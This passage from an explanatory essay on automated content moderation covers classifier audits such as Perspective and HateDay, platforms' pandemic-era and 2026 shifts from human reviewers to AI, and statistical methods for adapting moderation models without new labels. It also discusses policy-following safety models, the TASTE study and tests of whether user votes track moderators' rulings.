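Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 included it among the systems they tested, and 140 used it to measure online debate, filter training text for language models, or grade what such models write. Some trained a classifier on Perspective's scores and then tested it against Perspective, so a classifier that had learned Perspective's mistakes would do well. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and a classifier that copied both scores would look accurate. Hartmann and colleagues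 argue that researchers should build and govern their own replacement, so they dwell on Perspective's failures. They acknowledge that these failures are well documented partly because Jigsaw published more about its model than its competitors did about theirs.

### Balanced tests and rare violations

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared Perspective with commercial services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The audit used four public datasets of labelled text and sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. On 50,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, Amazon's service was right 92% of the time, Perspective 88% and Google's service 70%. Google's accuracy was lower because its service flagged 58% of the harmless comments.

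All the services did worse on hate that avoids slurs. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements that avoid slurs, Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful ones and Perspective missed 75%. Mentions of particular groups also led services to flag harmless statements. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Even the best of these figures would look much worse on live traffic. Hartmann and colleagues balanced every collection so that half the items were toxic, which makes it easy to compare error rates but says little about precision. If r is the recall, f is the share of harmless comments the model flags, and π is the prevalence, then

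precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Perspective caught 79.1% of the toxic items in Civil Comments and flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. Here is what those two rates would produce in 10,000 comments at different levels of prevalence:

| Share of comments that are toxic | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 3,955 | 165 | 96% |
| 5%, as on the example forum | 396 | 314 | 56% |
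| 0.7% | 55 | 328 | 14% |

The model's error rates stay the same and only the prevalence differs, as when the spam wave ended on the example forum. To reach 90% precision in the last row with the same recall, the model could flag only about one in 1,600 harmless comments, but it flagged one in 30.

In practice a forum would raise the threshold and accept lower recall. The error rates might also differ on live traffic, since most comments are about things like lunch or football and give a classifier little reason to flag them. But Hartmann and colleagues made the main test easier by keeping only the Civil Comments items on which all annotators agreed, while real moderators also have to rule on disputed comments.

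### A random day of Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, avoided the problem by testing classifiers on a random sample. They started from all the tweets of 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and drew 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet under detailed guidelines, and the majority decided. On average 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, which is where the last row of the table comes from. (The Reddit sample in *Hatevolution* had roughly 29% to 50%.)

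*Average precision* is the mean of the precision values measured at each hateful tweet in a list sorted from most to least suspicious. On this measure, the classifiers averaged 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic collections and 87% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written to probe particular weaknesses.

These numbers exaggerate how much worse the classifiers were at ranking tweets. Random sorting would give an average precision about equal to the prevalence, or 0.7%, and 9.4% is about 13 times that. Academic collections contain a larger share of hate, which raises any classifier's score. The average also includes some weak classifiers. Perspective did best in most of the samples, with 10% for English, 38% for French and 43% for India. But no classifier had both precision and recall above 50% on any sample, which would be too poor for a forum that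 removed posts automatically.

Much of the classifiers' difficulty came from posts that were offensive but not hateful. These were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful posts and made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample ranked as most hateful. Classifiers did better where the academic datasets for a language covered the same targets of hate as the tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. The amount of labelled data showed no significant relation to performance. Twelve samples are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a small set of labels from current traffic may help more than a large dataset about other targets.

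Tonneau and colleagues also estimated the workload of having people check the tweets the classifier flags. Reviewing the most suspicious 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. Catching more than 80% would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English.

The figures come from public classifiers and two small language models that were modest even by 2024 standards. Platforms have better private models and can also use reports, account histories and the surrounding conversation. Some of the samples contained very few hateful tweets, only 31 in Kenya, so the results for individual countries are uncertain. The best systems of late 2026 would very probably do better, but false alarms would still be a problem at a rate of 0.7%.

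### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their human reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied on their classifiers. This was the closest thing to an experiment on removing human oversight from a large platform.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube had too few reviewers to check every video its models flagged. Reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, so removing videos without review risked many mistakes. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let the software remove more and accept more mistakes. The company chose to remove more, especially for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

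YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June. The total for the previous quarter was six million, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50%.

The appeal figures give only a minimum for the share of removals that were wrong. YouTube reversed about 0.7% of removals in the first quarter and 1.4% in the second, and some of the owners who never appealed must also have had a case. The success rate of appeals does not imply that half of all removals were wrong, because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, and spammers have less reason to appeal than people whose legitimate videos were removed. YouTube had also added staff to handle appeals and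 mostly stopped giving penalty strikes for unreviewed removals, and both changes could have affected the numbers. But the success rate doubled when YouTube had just announced that it was accepting more errors, so the most likely explanation is that more of the removals were wrong. By September, YouTube was bringing human moderators back.

Facebook's removals fell in some categories and rose in others. The counts in the table come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*; his November 2020 report; and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Guy Rosen was the Facebook vice president in charge of this work.

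| Posts acted on in 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |

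Rosen attributed the drop in removals of self-injury and child exploitation posts to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge such posts and to improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies, so one missing human decision could leave many copies online. He attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese.

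However, the number of removals is a poor measure of how well moderation works. It rises when users post more forbidden material, when the classifier catches a larger share of it, and when the classifier makes more mistakes. Appeals would normally help to tell these causes apart, and the owner of the example forum could watch them as a warning sign, but Facebook largely stopped offering appeals when it lost its reviewers. EFF, a digital rights group, counted zero appeals on Instagram that quarter. Facebook also couldn't estimate the prevalence of nudity or violent content. It first published a prevalence figure for hate speech in Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

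Other factors confound the comparison. The reviewers left in March, so the first quarter was not entirely normal. People under lockdown probably posted different things. The number of self-injury posts Facebook acted on had already dropped from 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter, so the further fall to 911,000 may have continued an earlier trend. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists later changes to some 2020 figures, including those for self-injury on Facebook.

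On Instagram, action on self-injury content fell by almost four fifths, then returned to its old level a quarter later, when more reviewers were working. Better software may have contributed to the recovery, but it can't explain the fall. Reviewers seem to have accounted for much of the enforcement in that category, either directly or through rulings that helped to find copies. The three months with fewer reviewers are weaker evidence of how a model ages, since Facebook kept improving its classifiers and some reviewers kept working.

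### What a published error rate leaves out

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to report accuracy and error rates. This is an improvement on 2020, but "error rate" can mean several things.

Take the forum from the first section, whose model hid 600 of 10,000 comments in a week, 200 of them wrongly, and left up 100 that it should have hidden:

- If the moderator checks a sample of the hidden comments, the error rate is 200 out of 600, or 33%.
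- If the owner counts every decision, including the decisions to leave comments up, it is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.
- If the owner counts successful appeals, and authors appeal 3% of removals and win half the time, as on YouTube in spring 2020, the forum restores 9 comments out of 600, and the error rate is 1.5%.

These figures are all accurate, but a reader who sees only "1.5%" will get the wrong idea of the forum. The first and third also leave out the 100 bad comments that stayed up. The second includes them, but they hardly affect it when violations are rare.

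Meta's *Restored content metric* warns against treating restored posts as mistaken removals, because a post can be restored for other reasons, and posts restored in one quarter may have been removed in the previous one. Meta's published precision is a more useful number.

If the platform's own reviewers decide what counts as an error, the error rate measures whether the model follows the platform's policy, and it misses mistakes that the model and the reviewers share. An average over all languages can also hide bad results in some of them. In *HateDay*, the average precision was 23% for European languages and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Tonneau and colleagues complain that platforms' reports either omit detailed performance figures or present them misleadingly. A report would be much more informative if it gave precision, recall and prevalence for each language and type of violation,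 along with the sample size and who judged the sample.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

Several of the platforms that wanted their reviewers back in 2020 have been deliberately cutting review staff in 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, TikTok cut trust and safety jobs for the second year in a row (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes dismissed moderators contesting the change. Automation did not replace every lost job. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers and that the companies moved part of the work elsewhere.

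Meta has made the largest publicly known shift from human to AI moderation. In March 2026 it announced that it would use newer AI systems, built on large language models, across its apps and rely less on outside moderation firms (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). By June AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Accounts of the next step differ: Hutchinson's headline refers to replacing 90% of the staff, while APC, in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, describes AI taking over 90% of the moderation. These could mean very different staff cuts, since the posts that AI can't handle are likely to take the longest to review.

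There is a serious case for automating moderation. Human moderators view distressing material all day, and Hartmann and colleagues cite outsourced moderators who earned as little as $1.80 an hour. Humans also miss a lot. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which two researchers reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and moderators removed only about half. Automation can help smaller publishers too. In a Jigsaw press release, the publisher Cofina Media said Perspective had let it cut human moderation by 60% while the quality of comments improved, although a customer testimonial in a press release is weak evidence.

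Meta's own tests are more relevant because they compare the AI with the people it replaces. daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* summarises early results in which the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60% fewer errors. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes broader and more modest figures from November, when Meta said the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. If this advantage holds on live traffic, continuing to rely on human teams would mean more wrongful removals and more abuse.

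But Meta's statement doesn't include the human reviewers' error rate. If reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, the AI would be wrong 8.7% of the time, but if they were wrong 30% of the time, the AI's rate would be 26%. The statement also leaves out who decided what counted as a mistake.

Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much worse account in the same month, describing AI systems that handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage saying that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff. The employees also worried that users found it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. They may be unhappy about the layoffs, and they see the failures more than the successes, but their account and Meta's can both be true, because an average can improve while results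 get worse in the languages and difficult cases that make up a small part of the traffic.

The kind of mistake may change as well. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a 2025 comparison in which some language models flagged too little text as abusive, while others, trained on human feedback to be safe, flagged too much. The models in that comparison are old, but a platform that switches models should still expect to readjust its thresholds. A model can also repeat one misreading across millions of similar posts, whereas a single reviewer's misreading affects only the posts that reviewer handles.

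Meta says that experts will still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. That is sensible, but reviewing those cases can't show how well the AI decides the rest. A better test would be to have the AI and an ordinary reviewer separately rule on a random sample of live posts in each language. A panel of experienced moderators would then judge all the disagreements and a share of the agreements, without knowing who had made which ruling. Outside auditors can't run this test because they don't have the reviewers' rulings, but Meta could run it and publish the results.

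## Adapting the model without new labels

Suppose the moderator stops ruling in June and the forum has no usable votes either. The owner still has the frozen model, the old rulings and a steady supply of new comments. Researchers who study data streams call the delay between an item's arrival and its correct label *verification latency*. A bank that learns of fraud from customer complaints has a latency of a few weeks. When the labels never come, as on this forum, researchers call it *extreme verification latency*.

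New comments alone don't show how the moderator would rule on them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that adapting to unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about how the data have changed. Choosing a method therefore mostly means choosing an assumption, and the owner can't fully check any such assumption without the moderator's rulings.

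### Estimating how common bad comments are

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a clinic that trains a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it. In January, the model suddenly classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. Since the model hasn't changed, the mix of patients must have. But the true rate may not be 5%, because the model misses some cases and produces some false positives.

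If the owner knows how often the model makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards. With r, f and π standing for recall, false-alarm rate and prevalence as before, the share of all comments flagged, g, is

g = rπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (g − f) / (r − f)

If a model catches 80% of bad comments, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of this week's comments overall, the prevalence of bad comments is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Only 40% of the flagged comments are then bad.

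The same formula would have helped when the spam wave ended on the example forum. The model's flags fell from 6% of comments to about 2.9%. Given its recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this implies that 1% of comments were bad. By Bayes' rule, the owner should then raise the threshold for hiding a comment from 0.75 to about 0.94, provided the old scores were accurate during the wave. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the model, weighting each old example by how much more or less common its class has become, so each old bad comment would count as a fifth of a comment.

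With more than two classes, such as spam, abuse and off-topic posts, there is one equation per class, and the owner solves them together. Epidemiologists were using a version of this estimator in 1966.

The calculation has three conditions. Bad comments and good comments must each look the same as before, so that r and f keep their old values. The old rulings must include every class the owner wants to count, so the method can't count a new type of scam as a separate class. And the model must flag bad comments at a different rate from good ones, because otherwise r − f is zero and the flag rate can't be used to estimate prevalence. The model needn't otherwise be accurate or well calibrated, so the method is attractive for a forum with a mediocre classifier.

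The weak point is f. Here is what a flag rate of 8% implies if recall is still 80% but the false-alarm rate differs from the one the owner measured:

| Actual false-alarm rate | Actual prevalence |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 6% | 2.7% |
| 7% | 1.4% |

If the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 7%, the owner's estimate of 4% is almost three times the true figure, and only 14% of the flagged comments are bad. The flag rate is 8% in both cases, so the owner sees no difference.

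Even without any drift, f is only an estimate. An owner who measured the 5% on 500 good comments has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 7%, which leaves the prevalence anywhere between roughly 1.5% and 6.4%. Collecting more traffic won't narrow this. Lipton and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated class weights is, with high probability, at most

(C/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

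where n is the number of old labelled items, m the number of new unlabelled ones, k the number of classes and C a constant. The size of w reflects how far the class shares have moved, and σ is small when the model tells the classes apart badly. A busy forum can make the m term as small as it likes, but n stopped growing when the moderator stopped ruling.

The Reddit hate speech sample from Di Bonaventura and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well the correction might work on real text. By the earlier arithmetic, the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022, while GPT-4o's recall stayed at 81% and its false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 36%. GPT-4o would have flagged about 49% of the 2022 posts. Putting that figure and the 2017 error rates into the formula gives a prevalence of 36%. The correction would therefore have detected two thirds of the fall, much better than assuming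 that nothing had changed.

Whether to correct the model's scores for a change in prevalence depends on what kind of change the owner suspects. In medicine the disease causes the symptoms, so it is reasonable to expect pneumonia to look the same in January as in August. Spam is similar, because the spammer decides to advertise something and then writes the text. But with most rulings, the comment comes first and the moderator reacts to it. When an election fills the forum with borderline insults, the bad comments change in kind as well as in number. If the mix of comments changes but moderators would still rule the same way on any given comment (pure covariate shift), a well-calibrated model's scores would still be right, and the correction would make them wrong. The owner should probably use the correction only for surges and lulls in a familiar kind of abuse.

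### Learning from its own predictions

*Self-training* can sometimes teach the model a new word, which correcting for prevalence can't do. The model labels the new comments itself, then trains on those labels as if the moderator had supplied them. Many versions keep only the labels the model is most confident about.

A model can learn new words by training on its own labels because new words often appear alongside old ones. Suppose the model already treats "idiot" as a bad sign, but its training data had no examples of "gammon" as an insult. It labels comments containing both words "hide", and after training on enough of them it treats "gammon" as a bad sign too. But if people mostly use "gammon" in otherwise polite sentences, the model labels those comments "keep", and training on them makes it more likely to treat the word as harmless.

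Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found that self-training, in which a model retrains on labels it produces itself, works better in small steps. They used dated portraits of high school seniors, labelled by gender. A model trained on 2,000 photos from 1905 to 1935 was right on 98% of other photos from those years, but on only 75% of photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the late photos raised this to 77%. Self-training first on the 14,000 photos in between, one batch at a time in date order, raised it to 84%, recovering 9 of the 23 lost points without new human labels.

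The small steps help because fashions change little from one batch to the next, so the old model still labels most of the next batch correctly. The retrained model then fits the newer photos better and can label the batch after that. By 1969 the photos look so different that the original model mislabels a quarter of them, and training on those labels mostly preserves the mistakes.

The procedure also needs regularisation, a penalty that stops the model from fitting its labels with extreme weights. Without it, the model already fits every label it has just produced, so training on those labels does not push it to change. Accuracy without regularisation fell back to 77% on the portraits, and from 88% to 46% on a set of gradually rotating handwritten digits. Adding more unlabelled examples did not restore the lost accuracy.

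Errors compound because each round trains on the mistakes of the round before. Kumar, Ma and Liang proved that after one round

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

Loss runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model is wrong or unsure. ρ is how far the data moved, 1/R is the margin the model keeps between its boundary and the examples, and α* is the lowest loss that any model of the same type could achieve on the new data. The multiplier is at least 2, so the bound on the loss at least doubles each round. In one constructed case, the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data, and a model that starts at 1% can reach 50% within 14 rounds. That is a worst case, and the results on the portraits were much better. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) also improves the analysis of the same algorithm, so an owner shouldn't treat the doubling as a forecast.

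The theorem's assumptions fit a forum badly. It assumes that the share of each class stays the same, which is false whenever a spam wave starts or ends, and that the items themselves change a little at a time. Kumar, Ma and Liang also tested a different kind of gradual change, in which the old images stayed the same and new ones made up a growing share of each batch, and gradual self-training did not help. New topics probably reach a forum in much the same way. The first argument about electric bikes is as unfamiliar to the model as the thousandth, but such arguments become more common each month. Slang that spreads from one kind of sentence to another is closer to the gradual change in the portraits.

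Self-training can't reveal a new rule. If the moderator bans jokes about a politician's health, the text of the jokes doesn't change, so the model still labels them "keep".

### Adapting while the model runs

Self-training in batches at least leaves the owner time to look at each new version before using it. *Test-time adaptation* updates the model continuously as items come in. A common approach adjusts the model to make its predictions more certain, by reducing their entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is

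−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. Minimizing it is meant to make the model's predictions on unfamiliar items more confident. But a model can also become certain by giving every item the same answer, and over a long run many do something like this. On the example forum, a model that answered "keep" every time with complete certainty would have zero entropy and 95% accuracy.

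Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on very long streams of images whose distortions, such as noise and blur, kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Their alternative, which resets the model to its original state at regular intervals, matched or beat the earlier methods on every benchmark they tried.

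Later work has mostly refined the resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions have drifted too far, and gained 2 to 3 points over resetting on a regular schedule in nine runs of a million images each. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still describes models as "highly prone to collapse" over long periods.

Resetting suits these image streams because one distortion fades as another appears, and the original model remains a sensible place to restart. On a forum, the language may keep moving away from where it was in June, and each reset would then discard useful learning along with the damage. The forum's owner would also struggle to choose the settings. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* sets its parameters on a small, labeled, held-out part of one benchmark. An owner without rulings has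 nothing comparable, and can't tell whether the adapted model or the frozen one is right when they disagree. The frozen model, perhaps with a correction for prevalence, is the safer default.

### Giving the model the rules

The moderator can often write down a new rule that isn't in the comments and give it to a language model that judges by a written policy. Earlier safety classifiers such as Llama Guard came with their own list of forbidden content. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, released in 2025, and Mistral's Shieldstral, from 2026, as newer models that follow whatever policy the user puts in the prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another, built on a small version of Google's Gemma 3. This model accepts a policy in free text and has a quick mode that gives only a verdict and a slower one that first writes out how the policy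 applies.

Banning the jokes about a politician's health then takes one more sentence in the policy. But the model has to process the policy as well as the comment, and *Iris Content Guard* argues that this adds computation even when a team stores the processed policy and reuses it. It also notes that a written verdict gives a team no direct way to trade missed violations against false alarms. The forum's threshold of 0.75, for example, can't be applied to a verdict of "hide". Iris itself is a classifier that learns one policy during training, so it takes little compute to run, but it has the original problem that a new policy requires new training.

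An owner might get the advantages of both by having a policy-reading model label a few thousand recent comments and training a small classifier on the results. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a similar experiment on biased news writing, in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels came close to, or beat, classifiers trained on experts' labels, and beat the language models that did the labelling. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but if all three misread the policy in the same way, the small classifier will learn the misreading.

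These models agree with people quite often on clear-cut safety questions. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gave a written rubric to GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and compared its verdicts on AI systems' replies with human labels from two public datasets. They agreed on 91.9% of 16,422 items in one dataset and 93.0% of 11,708 in the other. *Cohen's κ*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for the first and 0.77 for the second. The second is lower despite the higher raw agreement because one verdict was much more common in that dataset, so two judges would agree about 70% of the time by chance. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because the original labellers may not have applied the rubric's rule about replies that commit to helping with something harmful.

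Agreement of 92% would still be too low for the forum to hide comments automatically. If 5% of comments were bad and the model misjudged 8% of the bad ones and 8% of the good ones, only 38% of the comments it hid would be bad.

Test collections with many violations can conceal a high false-alarm rate. *Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a system that checks AI agents' actions against policies its users can edit, and reports 85.2% accuracy on 11,909 content-safety cases. Yet the model wrongly flagged 54.3% of the safe cases. Both figures can be true only if at most 27% of the cases were safe. On the example forum, the same false-alarm rate would hide more than 5,000 good comments a week. The test bypassed the editable policies, so the errors don't necessarily come from how the model reads policies. Still, when choosing a safety model, it is worth checking the false-alarm rate before the accuracy.

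Language models did much worse in Alipour and colleagues' Reddit test, even when given each community's rules. In the safety datasets, the prompt and reply contain everything a judge needs, whereas a Reddit moderator also knows the regular members and years of unwritten custom.

Some of the shortfall may come from badly written policies, and an owner can test for that without new labels. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) compares policies by changing only their text and keeping the language model fixed. The forum's owner could do the same with old rulings on rules that haven't changed, revising the wording where the model and the moderator disagree and setting aside some rulings to test the final version. This test can't show how the model will apply a new rule.

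### When the standard is partly taste

Some overseers would struggle to write their standard down. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied an example close to their own work at Anthropic. They tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Models that could do this might take over some of the feedback researchers now give.

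An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They chose these criteria so that the 92 remaining pairs would be about as clear as such judgments get.

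The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. All the other models were within the range of random guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even 60% is barely above chance, and the ranking of the models means little. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%, based on scores that different people gave to the two proposals. Baig and colleagues got 83% when they used only the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both.

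Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the mistakes were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the research question closely, although their prompt included a rubric instruction not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, though that is only about three pairs.

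Adding examples of researchers' past preferences to the prompt helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection has some merit, since Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and none of the models got the discussion stage that had helped the humans. But the other leading models did not improve consistently with more reasoning, so it isn't clear that more time would close the gap.

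A low score on *TASTE* also doesn't show that the models have poor research judgment in general. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. The models in that test could see from the experiments whether an idea worked and change course, whereas the only right answer in *TASTE* is what a particular researcher thought. Some of the models' choices in *TASTE* might have led to better research, but a learned overseer has to predict what its human overseer would decide. If it disagrees with the forum's moderator, its prediction is wrong even if its arguments are good.

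The researchers' disagreement with each other hints at what was missing. Using the same rubric, they agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement reached 68% only among strongly confident judgments made after discussion. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal, and some from real differences over which techniques would work, which the rubric couldn't settle. A moderator can check for the same gap by giving the written rules and fifty old comments to a sensible person who has never visited the forum. If that person can't reproduce the rulings, the rules leave out something the moderator knows, and a language model given the same rules will probably miss it too.

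## Testing whether votes and engagement track the overseer

Forum readers often know things that the model can't learn from a comment's text and the written policy. For example, a reader may remember that the same joke was posted last week, or follow a link and find a scam. Votes could give the model some of this information, provided that readers downvote roughly the comments the moderator would hide.

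A proxy is *valid* if, with every reader voting and every vote recorded correctly, it would measure what the overseer cares about. Real votes have other faults, since only some readers vote and they can often see how others have voted. Correcting these faults would still leave a poor signal if readers and the moderator wanted different things.

### How to run the test

The owner needs comments that have both a vote record and a ruling. Old rulings are a poor source if they mostly concern comments that someone reported, so it is better to collect new ones:

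1. Draw comments at random from recent traffic, including some that nobody voted on.
2. Have the moderator rule on each comment without seeing the votes.
3. Work out how often readers downvoted the comments the moderator would hide (the proxy's recall, r) and the comments the moderator would keep (its false-alarm rate, f).
4. Repeat the calculation for each topic, group of authors and level of severity.
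5. Show the moderator some of the same comments again later, to see how often the two rulings match.
6. Run the whole test again after a few months, on new comments.

A downvote should multiply the odds that a comment is bad by r/f, where r is the chance that a bad comment gets a downvote and f is the chance that a good one does. If r is 60% and f is 10%, a downvote makes the odds six times as high. If r and f are equal, a downvote gives no information about whether the comment is bad.

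The repeat rulings can be used to estimate the highest correlation any proxy could reach with a single ruling. If two rulings on the same comment correlate at ρ, and the moderator's slips are random, even a perfect measure of their considered verdict would correlate with a single ruling at only √ρ. With ρ at 0.6 that limit is 0.77, so a proxy that correlates with single rulings at 0.5 would correlate with the considered verdict at about 0.65.

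### Users and moderators on r/ChangeMyView

Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, ran much of this test on a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers had approached 20 large communities, and only this one's moderators agreed to the whole study. They collected 441,000 comments from three months of 2021, along with users' reports and the moderators' actions. In spring 2022, 798 users each looked at five comments, nearly all of which had been reported. For each one, they chose what they would do as a moderator and predicted what the real moderators would do.

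More than 70% of the users rated their support at 4 or 5 out of 5 for four of the five rules, but their opinion of a particular comment poorly predicted what the moderators had done with it. The correlation was only 0.15 for the rule that a direct reply must challenge the original post. It was highest, at 0.45, for the rule about "deltas", the points that users award to someone who has changed their view. These correlations use a statistical model's estimate of the whole community's opinion of each comment, so polling more users wouldn't raise them.

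Users were also much more lenient than moderators. They expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under the first rule, but the moderators had removed 80%. Two users judged each comment, and both wanted it removed in only 32 of 244 cases. The owner could easily correct for leniency alone by hiding comments at a lower level of disapproval, but the low correlation is harder to correct because it means that users and moderators objected to different comments. When Koshy and colleagues showed users the rules and asked which ones each comment broke, users flagged comments at closer to the moderators' rate, but the correlations barely improved.

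Asking users to predict the moderators' decisions also didn't help much. Their predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own opinions, so users apparently had little else to base their predictions on.

Ordinary traffic might give better results. The sample consisted of reported comments, which their authors thought acceptable and at least one reader didn't, so it included few that everyone would keep. The moderators' decisions were also inconsistent. In a pilot, four moderators judged 134 old comments again and disagreed with the original decision 26% of the time, while users disagreed with it 30% of the time on the same comments. An ordinary user's judgment was therefore almost as good a guide to the original decision as another moderator's, although the pilot was small and the researchers had chosen its comments to include unusual cases.

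Real votes might also do worse than the survey. Survey participants read a comment in context and considered whether it should stay up, but many people who downvote a comment in a debate probably just disagree with it.

### Slashdot's voters

Agreement was much higher on Slashdot, a technology news site that left most of its moderation to users. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) covers two months of the site's logs from 2003. Slashdot gave users in good standing five points at a time to raise or lower the scores of comments, with a reason such as "Insightful" or "Troll" for each vote. Other users then judged whether these votes were fair. Of their roughly 1.6 million verdicts, 92% were "fair".

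Downvotes matter more to a forum looking for comments to hide, and the figure for them was 77%, compared with 94% for upvotes. The overall figure is close to the upvote figure because 79% of the votes were upvotes.

Even 77% is probably too high, because the judges could see each vote and the reason for it, and calling a vote fair is easier than independently casting the same one. The judges were also ordinary users, so their verdicts are good evidence that Slashdot's users shared a standard, but a trusted editor might have had a different one. Slashdot's paid staff cast 2.4% of the votes, and comparing those with users' votes on the same comments would be closer to the test a forum needs.

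Later voters often didn't correct unfair votes, so a forum that counts votes can't rely on the errors cancelling out. When at least two thirds of the judges called a downvote unfair, another user voted the comment back up only 40% of the time. For unfair upvotes, another user voted the comment back down 34% of the time.

### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

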